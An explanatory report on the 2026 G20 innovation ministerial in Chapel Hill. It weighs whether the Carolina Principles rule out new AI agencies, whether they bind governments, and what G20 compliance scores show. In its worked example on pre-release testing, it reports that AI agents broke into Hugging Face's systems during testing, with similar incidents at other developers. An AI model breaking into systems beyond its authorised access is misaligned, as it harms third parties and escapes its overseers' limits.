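# The Carolina Principles and the choice between existing regulators and new AI agencies

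## What did the G20 agree in Chapel Hill, and what counts as an AI agency?

On 2 September 2026, ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20) met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and endorsed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a non-binding document on technology policy proposed by the United States. In the part that drew most attention, ministers favour applying each sector's existing rules, such as those for medicine or aviation, to new technologies such as artificial intelligence. They would reserve new rules for problems that the existing ones cannot handle.

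A White House official told Reuters that the United States would press G20 members at the meeting not to create new regulatory organisations for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Some governments leave AI to existing regulators, while others have created dedicated bodies or plan to.

### The G20 and its meetings

The G20 is a forum in which large developed and emerging economies discuss economic cooperation. It began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and national leaders started meeting in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Despite its name, the G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union (Sunny K S, 2026, *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?*). It has no founding charter or permanent secretariat. A different country holds the presidency each year and organises the meetings, sets the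 priorities and sends the invitations. No standing office can overrule the host on who attends, which mattered a good deal in 2026.

G20 presidents and prime ministers meet once a year at the leaders' summit, and their joint declaration is the forum's main product. Before the summit, ministers for areas such as finance and trade meet separately, and each group tries to agree on a text in its own field. When ministers cannot all agree, the host can still issue a chair's statement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that such a statement does not need full consensus.

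The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. Public TV's *US holds first G20 Sherpa meeting without South Africa* reported that the US launched working groups on its priorities, including lighter regulation and new technologies, at the first meeting of the "sherpas", the officials who prepare the summit for their leaders. The G20 Research Group's *Road to the 2026 Miami Summit* (2026) lists the ministerial meetings that followed: finance in Asheville, innovation in Chapel Hill, energy in Houston, trade in Milwaukee and foreign affairs in Atlanta. The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

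The US Department of Commerce, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, hosted the Chapel Hill meeting on 1 and 2 September. It was held at the Carolina Inn, according to ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial puts Chapel Hill in global spotlight* (2026). Technology executives featured prominently on the programme. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke by video on the first day, and Musk criticised the European Union's technology rules. Geo News observed that the American goals largely matched what the biggest AI companies want.

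### The documents

Kratsios told the opening session that the working group on innovation had finished the Carolina Principles within a few months. Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, also reports that he told delegates that adopting the Principles would not mean standardising their regulatory bodies.

The full text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), consists of a preamble and 24 aims in three parts, which follow a technology from the laboratory to general use:

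- **Discovery and development** has seven aims, nearly all about research money and infrastructure. Ministers want to fund basic research in ways that attract private investment, cut the paperwork for grants and share what researchers learned from projects that governments dropped.
- **Validation and commercialisation** has eight. Several concern regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a firm may test a product under relaxed rules. Others cover faster permits for pilot projects and the use of government purchasing to create early markets.
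- **Adoption** has nine, and the passages on existing regulation are here. So is an aim to weigh the cost of delaying a technology, or going without it, when judging how to regulate it.

The Principles do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Kratsios presented this generality as their merit, and the Indian news agency IANS quoted him as saying that they could apply to "any novel development and within any legal system". The other papers set out what ministers agreed about AI in particular.

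The main one is the ministerial statement that the G20 (2026) issued on the same day. It has six sections, or pillars. The first summarises the Carolina Principles and adds that members aim to build their "own sovereign policy frameworks" on them. The second covers AI in public services, where ministers want to run pilots, measure the results and expand what works. The third covers workforce skills.

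The fourth pillar, on intellectual property, is the most cautiously worded. Ministers acknowledge both the consent of rightsholders and the exceptions to copyright, and leave each member to resolve the conflict between them through its own legal processes. The fifth pillar covers technical standards, and the sixth covers supply chains. Ministers also acknowledge the G20's earlier AI Principles, so the new document does not formally replace them.

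The third pillar refers to two other items, the AI Prosperity Objectives and the AI Prosperity Compact. The Objectives, which the G20 set out in a separate two-page paper, are nine goals for governments on training and work, including AI apprenticeships, credentials in AI skills, industry-funded doctorates and reskilling for public servants. Companies, universities and research institutions volunteer their support for those goals through the Compact. Neither the goals nor the Compact deals with who should regulate AI, although the preamble to the Objectives repeats the American preference for "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to deployment".

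### Who agreed

"That means we had all 20 countries agree," Lutnick said at the close, according to IANS. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), also reports consensus on both the statement and the Principles.

Consensus was an achievement by the standards of this year's G20. New Vision's *G20 finance leaders close talks marked by US welcoming Russia* (2026) reported that the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville had ended the day before with a chair's statement from which China partly dissented. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, called Chapel Hill the first sectoral ministerial of the American presidency to end in consensus documents, according to Шафирко's *Шадаев назвал успешной встречу G20 по инновациям в США* (2026) in the Russian outlet Vesti. The delegations reached consensus even though they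 posed for two group photographs so that the Europeans would not have to stand with the Russians.

Lutnick's number is harder to accept as stated, because the G20 has 21 members and the United States had excluded one of them all year.

In November 2025, President Donald Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to G20 meetings in the United States. He accused its government of mistreating white Afrikaners, a claim that analysts and officials widely dispute. The first sherpa meeting went ahead without South Africa. In April 2026, its finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, confirmed that Washington had not accredited the country for that month's G20 finance meetings. Bizcommunity, in *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026), interpreted this as exclusion for the rest of the year.

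Three weeks after Chapel Hill, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, was still expressing disappointment that other members had not spoken up about the country's exclusion, and said that South Africa would not gatecrash meetings, according to Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings*. In late October the United States also left South Africa out of the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta. IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026) reported that China objected. The invitation list for Miami omits South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

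South Africa almost certainly did not attend, though the evidence is circumstantial. None of these accounts mentions Chapel Hill by name, and neither the Principles nor the ministerial statement lists signatories. But the exclusion was in force before and after the meeting, and the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*, a review from November, treats it as covering the 2026 proceedings as a whole.

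Some of the other delegations are easier to identify. According to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, science and trade ministers from both member and guest countries attended. China sent a vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, who met the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations and called for a global system of AI governance, which differs from the American position. Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, took part, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*, a Thai report that draws on Kyodo. Canada had said beforehand that it would send officials to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

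If every member except South Africa came, 20 were present (18 countries and two unions). Lutnick may have had that count in mind, or he may have been using the forum's name. Either way, "all 20" can be true only of those present. In the Principles, the statement and the Objectives, the ministers call themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which is more careful wording than was used at the press conference. The British government, which takes over the presidency next, was equally careful when it published the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), attributing it to "the G20 ministers who met in North Carolina".

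The G20 also acted without one of its members in 2025, when it issued a 122-point declaration at the Johannesburg summit despite a US boycott, PBS reported. Unlike the United States, South Africa did not choose to miss the Chapel Hill meeting, and it is not among the governments that endorsed the Carolina Principles.

### What "AI agency" can mean

A government that wants to oversee AI can start with its existing regulators. A *sector regulator*, such as a medicines agency, banking supervisor or aviation authority, oversees one field, whatever technology the firms in it use. A *cross-sector regulator* is an existing body whose law applies across fields, such as a data protection, competition or consumer authority. An *AI authority* is a public body, or a unit within one, that a government sets up specifically to oversee AI.

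That last definition is broad, which causes much of the confusion about "new AI agencies". A committee that meets four times a year and a regulator that can fine a company millions might both be called AI agencies. Three powers distinguish them: making binding rules, inspecting (which includes demanding documents or testing a system without the owner's consent), and punishing. The table shows what each kind of body can usually do, though national laws vary.

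| Form | Make binding rules? | Inspect? | Punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating council | No, it advises | No | No |
| Technical institute | No, though it may publish test methods and guidance | Usually only if the developer agrees | No |
| AI unit inside an existing regulator | Only within the parent body's remit | Yes, with the parent's powers | Yes, with the parent's powers |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Yes, for its members, under a government agency's supervision | Yes, its members | Yes, by fining, suspending or expelling members |
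| Standalone AI regulator | Yes, as far as its statute allows | Yes | Yes, through fines and orders |

A coordinating council is meant to keep ministries and regulators from contradicting one another. One example is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where representatives of EU member states advise on how to apply the EU's AI law. A council can have a lot of influence if ministers listen to it, but companies have no legal duty to follow what it says.

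Technical institutes have expertise but lack the legal powers of regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, but depends largely on developers' willingness to give it access. If an institute finds something alarming, another body has to act on it. A legislature could give the institute a legal right of access, which would be a step towards making it a regulator.

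A unit inside an existing regulator is limited by that regulator's remit. A banking supervisor's AI team, for example, can examine the model a lender uses to score borrowers but can do very little about a chatbot company that does no banking. Much of the appeal of these units is that they are quick to create, often without new legislation. The European Commission's AI Office is harder to classify. It is part of an existing institution, but it works under a law written for AI and oversees general-purpose models, which have many uses across many sectors. Under the definition used here, it is a fairly strong AI authority.

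The self-regulatory organisation is little known outside finance. An industry pays for a body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, and a government agency supervises that body. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. It examines firms and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A similar body for AI would not strictly be an AI authority, because it would not be public. But it could give a country a powerful new rule-maker for AI, and the country could still truthfully say it had created no new government agency.

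Only the standalone regulator holds all three powers in its own right, over AI companies in any sector. It normally needs a statute, a budget and specialised staff, and it has to settle which responsibilities belong to it and which to existing regulators.

New rules do not require a new body. Kratsios's example at Chapel Hill was commercial drone delivery, which needed new regulation because the existing aviation rules were not designed for it. In the United States, the existing aviation regulator can write such rules. Kratsios objected to new "regulatory organisations", a term that would ordinarily cover a standalone regulator and perhaps a self-regulatory organisation, but hardly a council, a testing institute or an AI team at the banking supervisor.

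## Does the agreed text rule out new AI agencies?

The agreed text does not rule out new AI agencies. In Chapel Hill, ministers agreed on how governments should regulate new technologies but left open which bodies should write or enforce the rules. Much of the press nevertheless reported the Carolina Principles as a promise to avoid new AI regulators. The mistake is understandable, because the White House had said it wanted such a promise and the wording gives opponents of a new agency some support.

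### What ministers endorsed

Part III of the G20 text, which covers the adoption of technology, is the most likely place for a ban on new agencies. In clause III.1, ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific frameworks to emerging technologies "where appropriate", because such frameworks come with "domain expertise, enforcement tools, and contextual understanding of risks". For example, a medical device regulator already knows how to read a clinical trial and can already order a product off the market. A government that puts AI diagnostic tools under medical device law gets both that expertise and those enforcement powers.

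Ministers set no test for when a sector framework is appropriate, so each government decides for itself. III.1 is also about governing the *use* of technologies, so it does not obviously cover how a company builds and tests a model before anyone uses it.

In clause III.2, ministers want new regulation to concentrate on novel problems that existing law "cannot adequately address", and to fill gaps without duplicating protections that people already have. They evidently expected some new rules. The word "adequately" matters because a law can cover a harm and still deal with it badly. For example, a government could reasonably identify a gap under III.2 if existing law lets victims sue after an accident but gives nobody the power to prevent one.

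Under clause III.3, governments should rely on existing law "where possible". Where it does "not fit neatly", they should give regulators the flexibility to choose a suitable pathway, meaning the route by which a firm gets approval or shows that it complies. The chosen pathway should then stay clear, stable and predictable for the firms that depend on it. This is the only clause in the Principles that contains the word "regulators". Ministers probably meant existing regulators, since the clause is about making existing law work, but they did not specify.

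Two later clauses concern keeping rules up to date and counting their costs. In III.5, ministers aim to revise rules when technical change or experience shows that they are "no longer appropriately calibrated". The clause applies equally to rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak, although it was natural to read it as a call for looser rules when Elon Musk was calling for less regulation at the same meeting.

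In III.6, ministers ask governments to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", which is the benefit people miss when a useful technology arrives late or never. If a regulator takes two extra years to approve a tool that detects cancer earlier, patients go without that earlier detection for two years. An agency that had to approve every AI product individually would do badly by this measure. However, ministers added "among other factors", so governments should weigh delay against other considerations, including safety.

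The remaining four aims in Part III concern technical standards, infrastructure, digital literacy and voluntary international cooperation. None specifies which public bodies a government may create.

The preamble makes it even harder to read the Principles as prohibiting new agencies. In it, ministers recognise members' "unique national circumstances" and want governments to apply the Principles flexibly. They also ask each government to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over how it governs new technologies. A government that decides its circumstances call for a dedicated AI authority is doing roughly what the preamble describes.

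In the G20's ministerial statement, ministers repeat the sentence on sovereignty and describe their national policy frameworks as "informed by" the Principles. This is a loose connection, since a policy can be informed by advice it does not follow. Ministers also repeat the preference for sector-specific approaches "where appropriate", but they do not ask members to avoid new agencies, and the statement does not contain the word "regulators". Ministers do not ask members to stay out of international AI bodies in either document.

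Ministers also did not write that new agencies are welcome. A government that creates one can therefore cite the Principles as encouragement only by arguing from particular clauses, as set out below.

### How the press came to report a ban

The White House official's remark about new regulatory organisations, which Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 1 September, described American aims rather than the contents of the document.

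Before the meeting opened, Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* cited a Bloomberg report of a stronger version, in which governments would *commit*, under the Carolina Principles, to avoid creating new bodies to regulate AI. Kratsios had reposted that report on social media. Agence France-Presse (2026), in an Arabic story for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gave a fuller list of the commitments Bloomberg had described. Besides avoiding new bodies, governments would rely on existing sector regulators instead of a European-style general AI law, and would work with companies to test models.

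Bloomberg repeated this account after the ministers endorsed the text. Its report, published in The Star as *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, says the document calls on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". The text contains no such request, although it does contain other points in Bloomberg's summary, such as the preference for sector-specific rules (III.1) and the downsides of delay (III.6).

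TechRepublic published *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) two days later. The headline is defensible if "push" means the American campaign as a whole, but the article lists among the agreed principles a preference for existing regulators and a preference for rules about demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, and neither is in the text. The second closely resembles the advice that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave at the meeting. In both cases, the article seems to present a position that somebody argued for in Chapel Hill as one that ministers agreed to.

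Other reporters stayed closer to the wording. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, described a preference for existing sector rules over new requirements and did not mention agencies. *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026), from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, reported a call to refrain from regulations that would hinder innovation. Both reports were about rules, though they made the agreement sound a little stricter than it is. The hosts' own summary of the Principles, from the U.S. Department of Commerce, listed investment in research, stronger routes to market and "trusted technology adoption and deployment". It did not claim that the Principles ruled out new agencies.

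Bloomberg may have seen an earlier draft, before other members had a clause on agencies removed. Officials may have briefed reporters on what they hoped the Principles would achieve, or a journalist may have paraphrased "existing frameworks" as "no new regulators". No earlier draft appears to be public, so comparing versions cannot settle the question. Reporters at the meeting had little to check their accounts against. Courtney Rozen and JC Whittington, also of Reuters, noted that Kratsios did not give them a copy of the document on 1 September, though he told them China had already signed it.

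That detail makes a last-minute deletion less likely. Kratsios told the opening session that the working group had finished the Principles, and by that afternoon he was reporting Chinese agreement. If the draft ever included a clause on agencies, negotiators probably dropped it before the ministers arrived. The White House official's promise to "press" members would then have meant persuading them at the meeting, when the text was already more or less fixed. This is an inference from timing, and a published draft could prove it wrong.

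The closest thing to an earlier version is a phrase from Kratsios's prepared remarks, which Rozen saw before he delivered them. It can be set beside the two texts that ministers endorsed:

| Source | Wording on new regulation |
|---|---|
| Kratsios's prepared remarks, quoted by Rozen | "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" |
| III.2 of the Carolina Principles | "Focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" |
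| Ministerial statement, first pillar | "focusing any new regulation on novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address" |

The adopted wording is softer because *focusing* regulation on novel problems makes them a priority but still allows some regulation of other problems, while *reserving* it for them would allow none. The adopted wording is also more specific, because ministers explained that the novel problems that count are those existing law cannot adequately handle. If existing law can adequately handle a new problem, III.2 gives no reason for a new rule.

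Kratsios's use of "reserve" rather than "focus" is not enough to conclude that Europeans or Canadians softened the wording in negotiations. He was giving a speech, where people often shorten things, and he may have had the final text in front of him and preferred a crisper verb. Even his stricter phrase is about regulation, so if the Principles had included it unchanged, a government could still have created an agency to enforce the rules that phrase permits.

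The statement's version leaves out "adequately", a seemingly small omission that sets a much higher bar for new rules if the text is read literally. Existing law can address nearly any harm in some way, if only by allowing a lawsuit afterwards, so very few problems would qualify. The Principles are the better guide to what ministers meant because they are the fuller text, which the statement summarises, but a politician arguing against a new AI law might still prefer to quote the statement.

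### The case that the text disfavours new agencies anyway

An opponent of new agencies can concede all of this and still argue that the Principles count against them.

The argument begins with the reasons in III.1 for using existing frameworks: expertise, enforcement tools and an understanding of risk. These belong largely to organisations. Knowledge of banks, for example, lies with the supervisors who apply a banking statute rather than in the statute itself. So when ministers recommend existing frameworks for these advantages, they are in effect recommending existing regulators.

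III.2 adds to the difficulty because it is meant to keep new rules few and narrow, which leaves a new regulator with little to enforce. Under III.3, existing regulators would usually get the first chance to adapt when the law fits badly. If products had to wait while a government passed a statute, hired staff and settled who was responsible for what, opponents could use III.6 to count those years against a new agency.

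Under these clauses, anyone who proposes a new agency would have to explain why no sector framework is appropriate, why existing law is inadequate and why giving current regulators more flexibility would not fix the problem. The G20 cannot compel governments to follow the text, but The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026), an analysis written before the meeting, explains that language agreed there becomes a reference point for governments when they act at home and can affect what national regulators believe they are allowed to do.

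The argument establishes a preference for starting with existing law, and usually with the regulators who apply it. It does not establish a presumption against every new body, because many of the bodies that governments might create would help existing law work. A technical institute that tests models for the banking supervisor and the medicines agency makes no rules. It supplies expertise that both lack, which strengthens the "domain expertise" that III.1 relies on. A council that keeps regulators from issuing contradictory guidance serves III.2's aim of avoiding duplication. The clauses count much more strongly against a standalone regulator with its own rulebook, and most strongly against one that would take over AI in medicine and banking from existing regulators.

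Even a standalone regulator could be consistent with the Principles if it only filled a real gap in the law. Suppose a government finds a harm that no existing law adequately covers and writes a narrow rule against it, as III.2 permits. If an existing regulator has the right staff and powers to enforce that rule, giving it the job is plainly closer to the spirit of Part III. If none does, the Principles contain no reason to choose an unsuitable regulator just because it already exists.

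Kratsios's assurance that members need not standardise their regulatory bodies also suggests that the text leaves room for new AI agencies. The Next Web observed that an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a summit speech, but the United States did not get an agreed sentence on this subject. An American official could object that another country's new AI authority goes against the spirit of Chapel Hill, and may be right, depending on its design, but could not quote a line in the document to support the objection.

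### A worked example: testing frontier models before release

Suppose a G20 member proposes a new public authority to test the most capable AI models. Developers would have to submit each of these models before release. The authority would have 30 days to find out whether the model could, for example, help an amateur attack a power grid, and could block its release until the developer had fixed any serious problem.

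The idea is plausible. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, modelled on the body that oversees stockbrokers, to test the most powerful systems before release. Rozen and Whittington reported that he also urged G20 officials in Chapel Hill to set up safety tests. The United States already reviews some models for up to 30 days before release, on a voluntary basis. The proposal would add a permanent body with the power to compel compliance.

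Under III.1, the opponent would first argue that whether a model is dangerous depends on who uses it and for what. A hospital regulator can see how doctors rely on a model's advice, while a central laboratory sees only how the model answers test questions. The preamble also tells governments to learn from how earlier technologies developed, and Kratsios warned delegates against treating every technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

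The supporter would answer that there is no sector framework to apply, because a frontier model before release is not yet a medical or banking product and may later become part of both. III.1 is about governing use, so it has little bearing on a test done before use begins. The opponent can reply that sector regulators will catch the problems once people start using the model. That may well be true of errors in medical advice, but if the danger is that the model could help someone attack a power grid, waiting until it is used defeats the purpose of the test. On this clause the supporter has the better argument, provided the authority tests for dangers that cut across sectors and leaves medical accuracy to the medical regulator.

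**III.2** depends on the state of existing law. The supporter would probably mention Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that act with little human supervision) had broken into Hugging Face's internal systems during testing. Agence France-Presse reported similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. An AI system that breaks into another company while its developer is testing it is surely a novel consideration. Laws against computer intrusion were mostly written with human intruders in mind, and they apply after the break-in. The supporter would conclude that the law addresses the harm, but not adequately.

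The opponent has two good replies. First, civil liability already covers losses like Hugging Face's, and a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them. The second reply is harder for the supporter to answer. The break-in happened during testing, so an authority that receives a finished model shortly before release would have been too late to stop it. The example therefore shows a possible gap in the supervision of how developers run their tests, and under III.2, governments should scope new rules to that gap. To meet this objection, the supporter would need to add safety requirements for developers' test environments or choose a better example, such as a model that turns out after release to be very good at finding ways into hospital networks.

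The ministerial statement omits the word "adequately", which could decide this exchange. If the threshold is law that "cannot address" a problem, the opponent only has to point to any statute on computer crime. Adding "adequately" would require the two sides to argue about how well the statute works.

An opponent of new agencies can quote the instruction in III.3 to rely on existing law where possible. A cybersecurity agency could publish guidance on testing, and existing regulators could ask for the results when a firm in their sector adopts a model. A new authority would unsettle companies for years before it made anything more predictable. The Next Web, while arguing for the other side, fairly set out the broader worry that institutions built now would be designed around a technology nobody understands well and would be slow to correct. Tests written for this year's models may be useless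 for next year's, and a pathway that changes with every generation of models would not be stable.

The supporter would cite the same clause in favor of a new authority, because ministers want a pathway that is clear, transparent and evidence-based. An authority with published tests and a fixed 30-day limit could offer that, whereas an informal arrangement may not. Axios (2026) reported that the White House does not plan to release the framework for its own voluntary reviews. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." A smaller developer might wonder what would happen if it declined, and has no published rule to consult.

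Both sides could also look for support outside these clauses. The supporter would welcome II.3, where ministers aim to support real-world testing, including testing infrastructure, and II.4, where they want the results to inform new or revised regulations. But Part II treats testing mainly as a way to get products to market sooner, often under relaxed rules and with voluntary standards, so an authority that can hold a product back fits poorly with it. The ministerial statement is just as divided. Ministers encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI", which a testing body would do, but a few lines earlier they express confidence that consumers will pick the models that suit them best "through free market competition". Consumers can judge whether a chatbot writes good letters, but they have no practical way to find out whether it would help someone else attack the power grid.

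A government that wanted this authority could stay close to the Principles mainly through the authority's design. It would confine the tests to dangers that no sector regulator covers, publish the criteria, keep to the deadline and pass the findings to existing regulators for use in their own fields. The further the proposal moved from this design, for instance by having the authority also license ordinary business software, the more of Part III its opponents could quote against it.

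## Does the endorsement bind any government?

The endorsement does not bind any government. A government that endorsed the Carolina Principles in September could set up a powerful AI regulator tomorrow without breaching any legal duty to the G20. Other members could complain, but no court would hear the complaint and no G20 body could impose a penalty.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Kratsios told reporters that China had signed the Principles, but a signature creates legal duties only if the parties intend it to. The ministers avoided wording that would express an obligation. In the G20 text they "support" the Principles, and each of the three lists of aims opens with "We aim to". They set no deadlines and created no procedure for reporting or reviewing progress.

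The G20 ministerial statement uses firmer verbs for other subjects than for regulation. Ministers "will pursue practical measures" to develop and buy AI for public services, and they "will actively engage the private sector" on supply chains. The passages on regulation use "aim to" or "governments should". Diplomats negotiate such verbs closely, so the difference probably reflects how little members wanted to promise about their own rules. Even "will" would have made a political promise rather than a legal one.

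This is normal for the G20, which makes no binding decisions. allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20* quotes a diplomat who called the G20 a "ginger group", meaning one that stirs other bodies, such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO), into action. Any effect the Principles have will come about in a similar way, through leaders repeating them, politicians quoting them at home or negotiators using them in trade talks.

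### The precedent of 2019

The G20 has endorsed AI principles once before. In June 2019, its trade and digital ministers agreed on the G20 AI Principles in Tsukuba, Japan, and its leaders welcomed them as a non-binding text in Osaka about three weeks later. The ministers took the wording from a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

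Half of the 2019 text is for the people who build and run AI systems. They should make AI that benefits people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, explain enough for people to challenge a result, keep systems secure and safe, and answer for how those systems work. The other half is for governments, which should fund research, build digital infrastructure, help AI move from the laboratory into use, train workers and cooperate internationally. Ministers also encouraged controlled experiments and regular review of regulations, two ideas that reappear in the Carolina Principles. The ministers did not say which public bodies should oversee AI.

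Leaders have repeated this text for years. Stal finds in *AI and the G20* that the next summits, in Riyadh, Rome and Bali, reinforced existing AI commitments but added little that was concrete. In New Delhi in 2023, leaders reaffirmed the 2019 Principles and adopted a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. They reaffirmed the Principles again in Johannesburg in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States stayed away from Johannesburg and declined to join that declaration. Less than ten months later, the United States hosted the Chapel Hill meeting, where ministers acknowledged the 2019 Principles in both the ministerial statement and the AI Prosperity Objectives.

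There is good evidence that G20 language on AI lasts, but much less that it steers governments towards one kind of regulator. After 2019, the European Union and South Korea passed general AI laws, and the EU set up new bodies to apply its law. Britain left most oversight to its existing regulators. In the United States, President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to develop AI safeguards in 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. All of these governments had endorsed the same principles, and each could defend its choice by quoting them. EU negotiators settled the main terms of their AI law only three months after the New Delhi summit and saw no conflict with a pro-innovation approach.

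The precedent is imperfect, because ministers stated a preference for sector frameworks in the Carolina Principles but not in the 2019 text.

Members are more careful about endorsing a text that might harm their interests. Stal notes that at the same Osaka summit, India and South Africa refused to join the Osaka Track, a process for writing international rules on data flows and digital trade, because they feared for their digital sovereignty and development. Their refusal suggests that the AI Principles won broad support partly because they required so little of members.

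G20 promises can also lapse. Leaders promised in 2009 to phase out fossil fuel subsidies, but in 2025 they did not mention the phase-out (Stuff, 2025). The 2019 AI Principles had an advantage because the OECD has permanent staff who update its recommendation and track national policies. No comparable organisation does this for the Carolina Principles.

### Quoting the text at home and in trade talks

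The Next Web expects governments to cite G20 wording at home but gives no example. On its website, the British government describes the ministerial statement as setting out "agreements and deliverables", but this does not mean the government relies on it. Japan's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, told a press conference that his country would work to use AI for growth, and Jiji Press reported no promise from him about regulators.

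The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is a better example of international wording that entered domestic law. EU legislators followed it closely when they wrote their own because they wanted companies to face similar definitions in different countries. A legislature has less reason to copy the phrase "where appropriate".

The evidence from trade talks is indirect. The United States has used tariffs to press the EU to loosen its digital rules, but The Star does not connect that pressure to the Carolina Principles. An American negotiator would find more useful language in the ministerial statement. In its fifth and sixth pillars, ministers affirm that regulations should avoid "unnecessary obstacles to international trade" and seek to address "unnecessary market access barriers". The first phrase closely follows an agreement on technical regulations that already binds WTO members. A country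 challenging another's AI rules could therefore bring its legal case under WTO law and cite Chapel Hill for political effect.

Governments act as if G20 wording matters, since they spend months negotiating it. The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, expects later talks at the G20, the UN and the WTO to draw on the Johannesburg declaration (*Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report*, 2026). That is a forecast, and even if negotiators do quote the declaration, they may not persuade anyone.

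### What the compliance scores measure

The G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, has tracked since 2009 whether members do what their leaders promise at summits. Its analysts first identify the commitments in a leaders' declaration, defining a commitment as a specific, public and collective statement of what members intend to do. A promise with a soft verb can still count, and they scored one from the 2024 Rio de Janeiro summit that begins "We also aim to address the challenges of fertilizer shortages".

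For each commitment they study, the analysts give every member one of three scores:

- **+1** for full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for failing to comply or acting against the commitment

They then average the scores and convert the average, *S*, into a percentage, *P*, with the formula *P* = 50 × (*S* + 1).

*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) applied this method to 13 of the 174 commitments from Rio. Members averaged +0.40, or 70% (50 × 1.40), close to the 71% that the G20 Research Group reports as the G20's overall average.

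If every member had started work on a promise and none had finished, each would score 0 and the published percentage would be 50%. A result of 70% therefore does not mean that members kept 70% of their promises.

The group has also scored commitments on digital platforms and AI:

| What the analysts scored | Members | Average score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 selected Rio commitments, final | 21 | +0.40 | 70% |
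| Rio commitment on digital platforms, interim | 21 | +0.10 | 55% |
| Rio commitment on digital platforms, final | 21 | +0.57 | 79% |
| New Delhi commitment on AI, final | 20 | +1.00 | 100% |

In the Rio commitment on digital platforms, leaders stressed that platforms should be transparent and responsible, and promised to work with them on this. The G20 Research Group found five members in full compliance at the interim stage. In the final assessment it found 13 in full compliance and seven in partial compliance, and only Mexico scored −1. The score depends heavily on when the assessment period ends, but Wu and Kaur give three different end dates for the final period, ranging from May to November 2025, so it is unclear how long members had to improve.

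The 100% score for AI is for keeping a promise the leaders made in New Delhi to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", as quoted by the G20 Research Group. A government could keep that promise just by attending and taking part in meetings, so the score doesn't show whether it regulated AI well, or through which bodies.

The studies also cannot show that the G20 caused what members did. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, in 2022. Enforcing that law is in line with the Rio commitment, but the EU would surely have enforced it without the Rio summit. To measure the G20's influence, researchers would have to estimate what each government would have done without the promise. They could perhaps do this by comparing members with similar countries outside the forum, but the compliance scores include no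 such comparison.

The choice of commitments may raise or lower the average. Analysts prefer promises that they can measure and that members can at least partly carry out within a year, which probably excludes some of the hardest. They also rely on public information, so a government that publicises its work may score better than one that works quietly. Members seem less sure of the forum than a 70% average might suggest. In a survey for South Africa's G20 presidency, their answers suggested that they see it as less effective than they once did, according to The Citizen's *G20@20 report*.

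The figures for individual countries show how easily a new government can drop its predecessor's promises. The United States came last on the Rio commitments, at 27%, with a score of −1 on eight of the 13. Biden had attended the Rio summit, and Trump took office two months later. A future American president could treat the Carolina Principles the same way.

The Research Group draws its commitments from leaders' declarations, so its studies will include the Chapel Hill text only if the leaders take it up. Even then, a high score would show little about whether a government had created a new AI agency. For example, the EU could get the top score for applying existing sector rules to new technologies "where appropriate" because its medicines and banking regulators already apply their rules to AI. Its AI Office would not lower that score.

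### The leaders' summit in Doral

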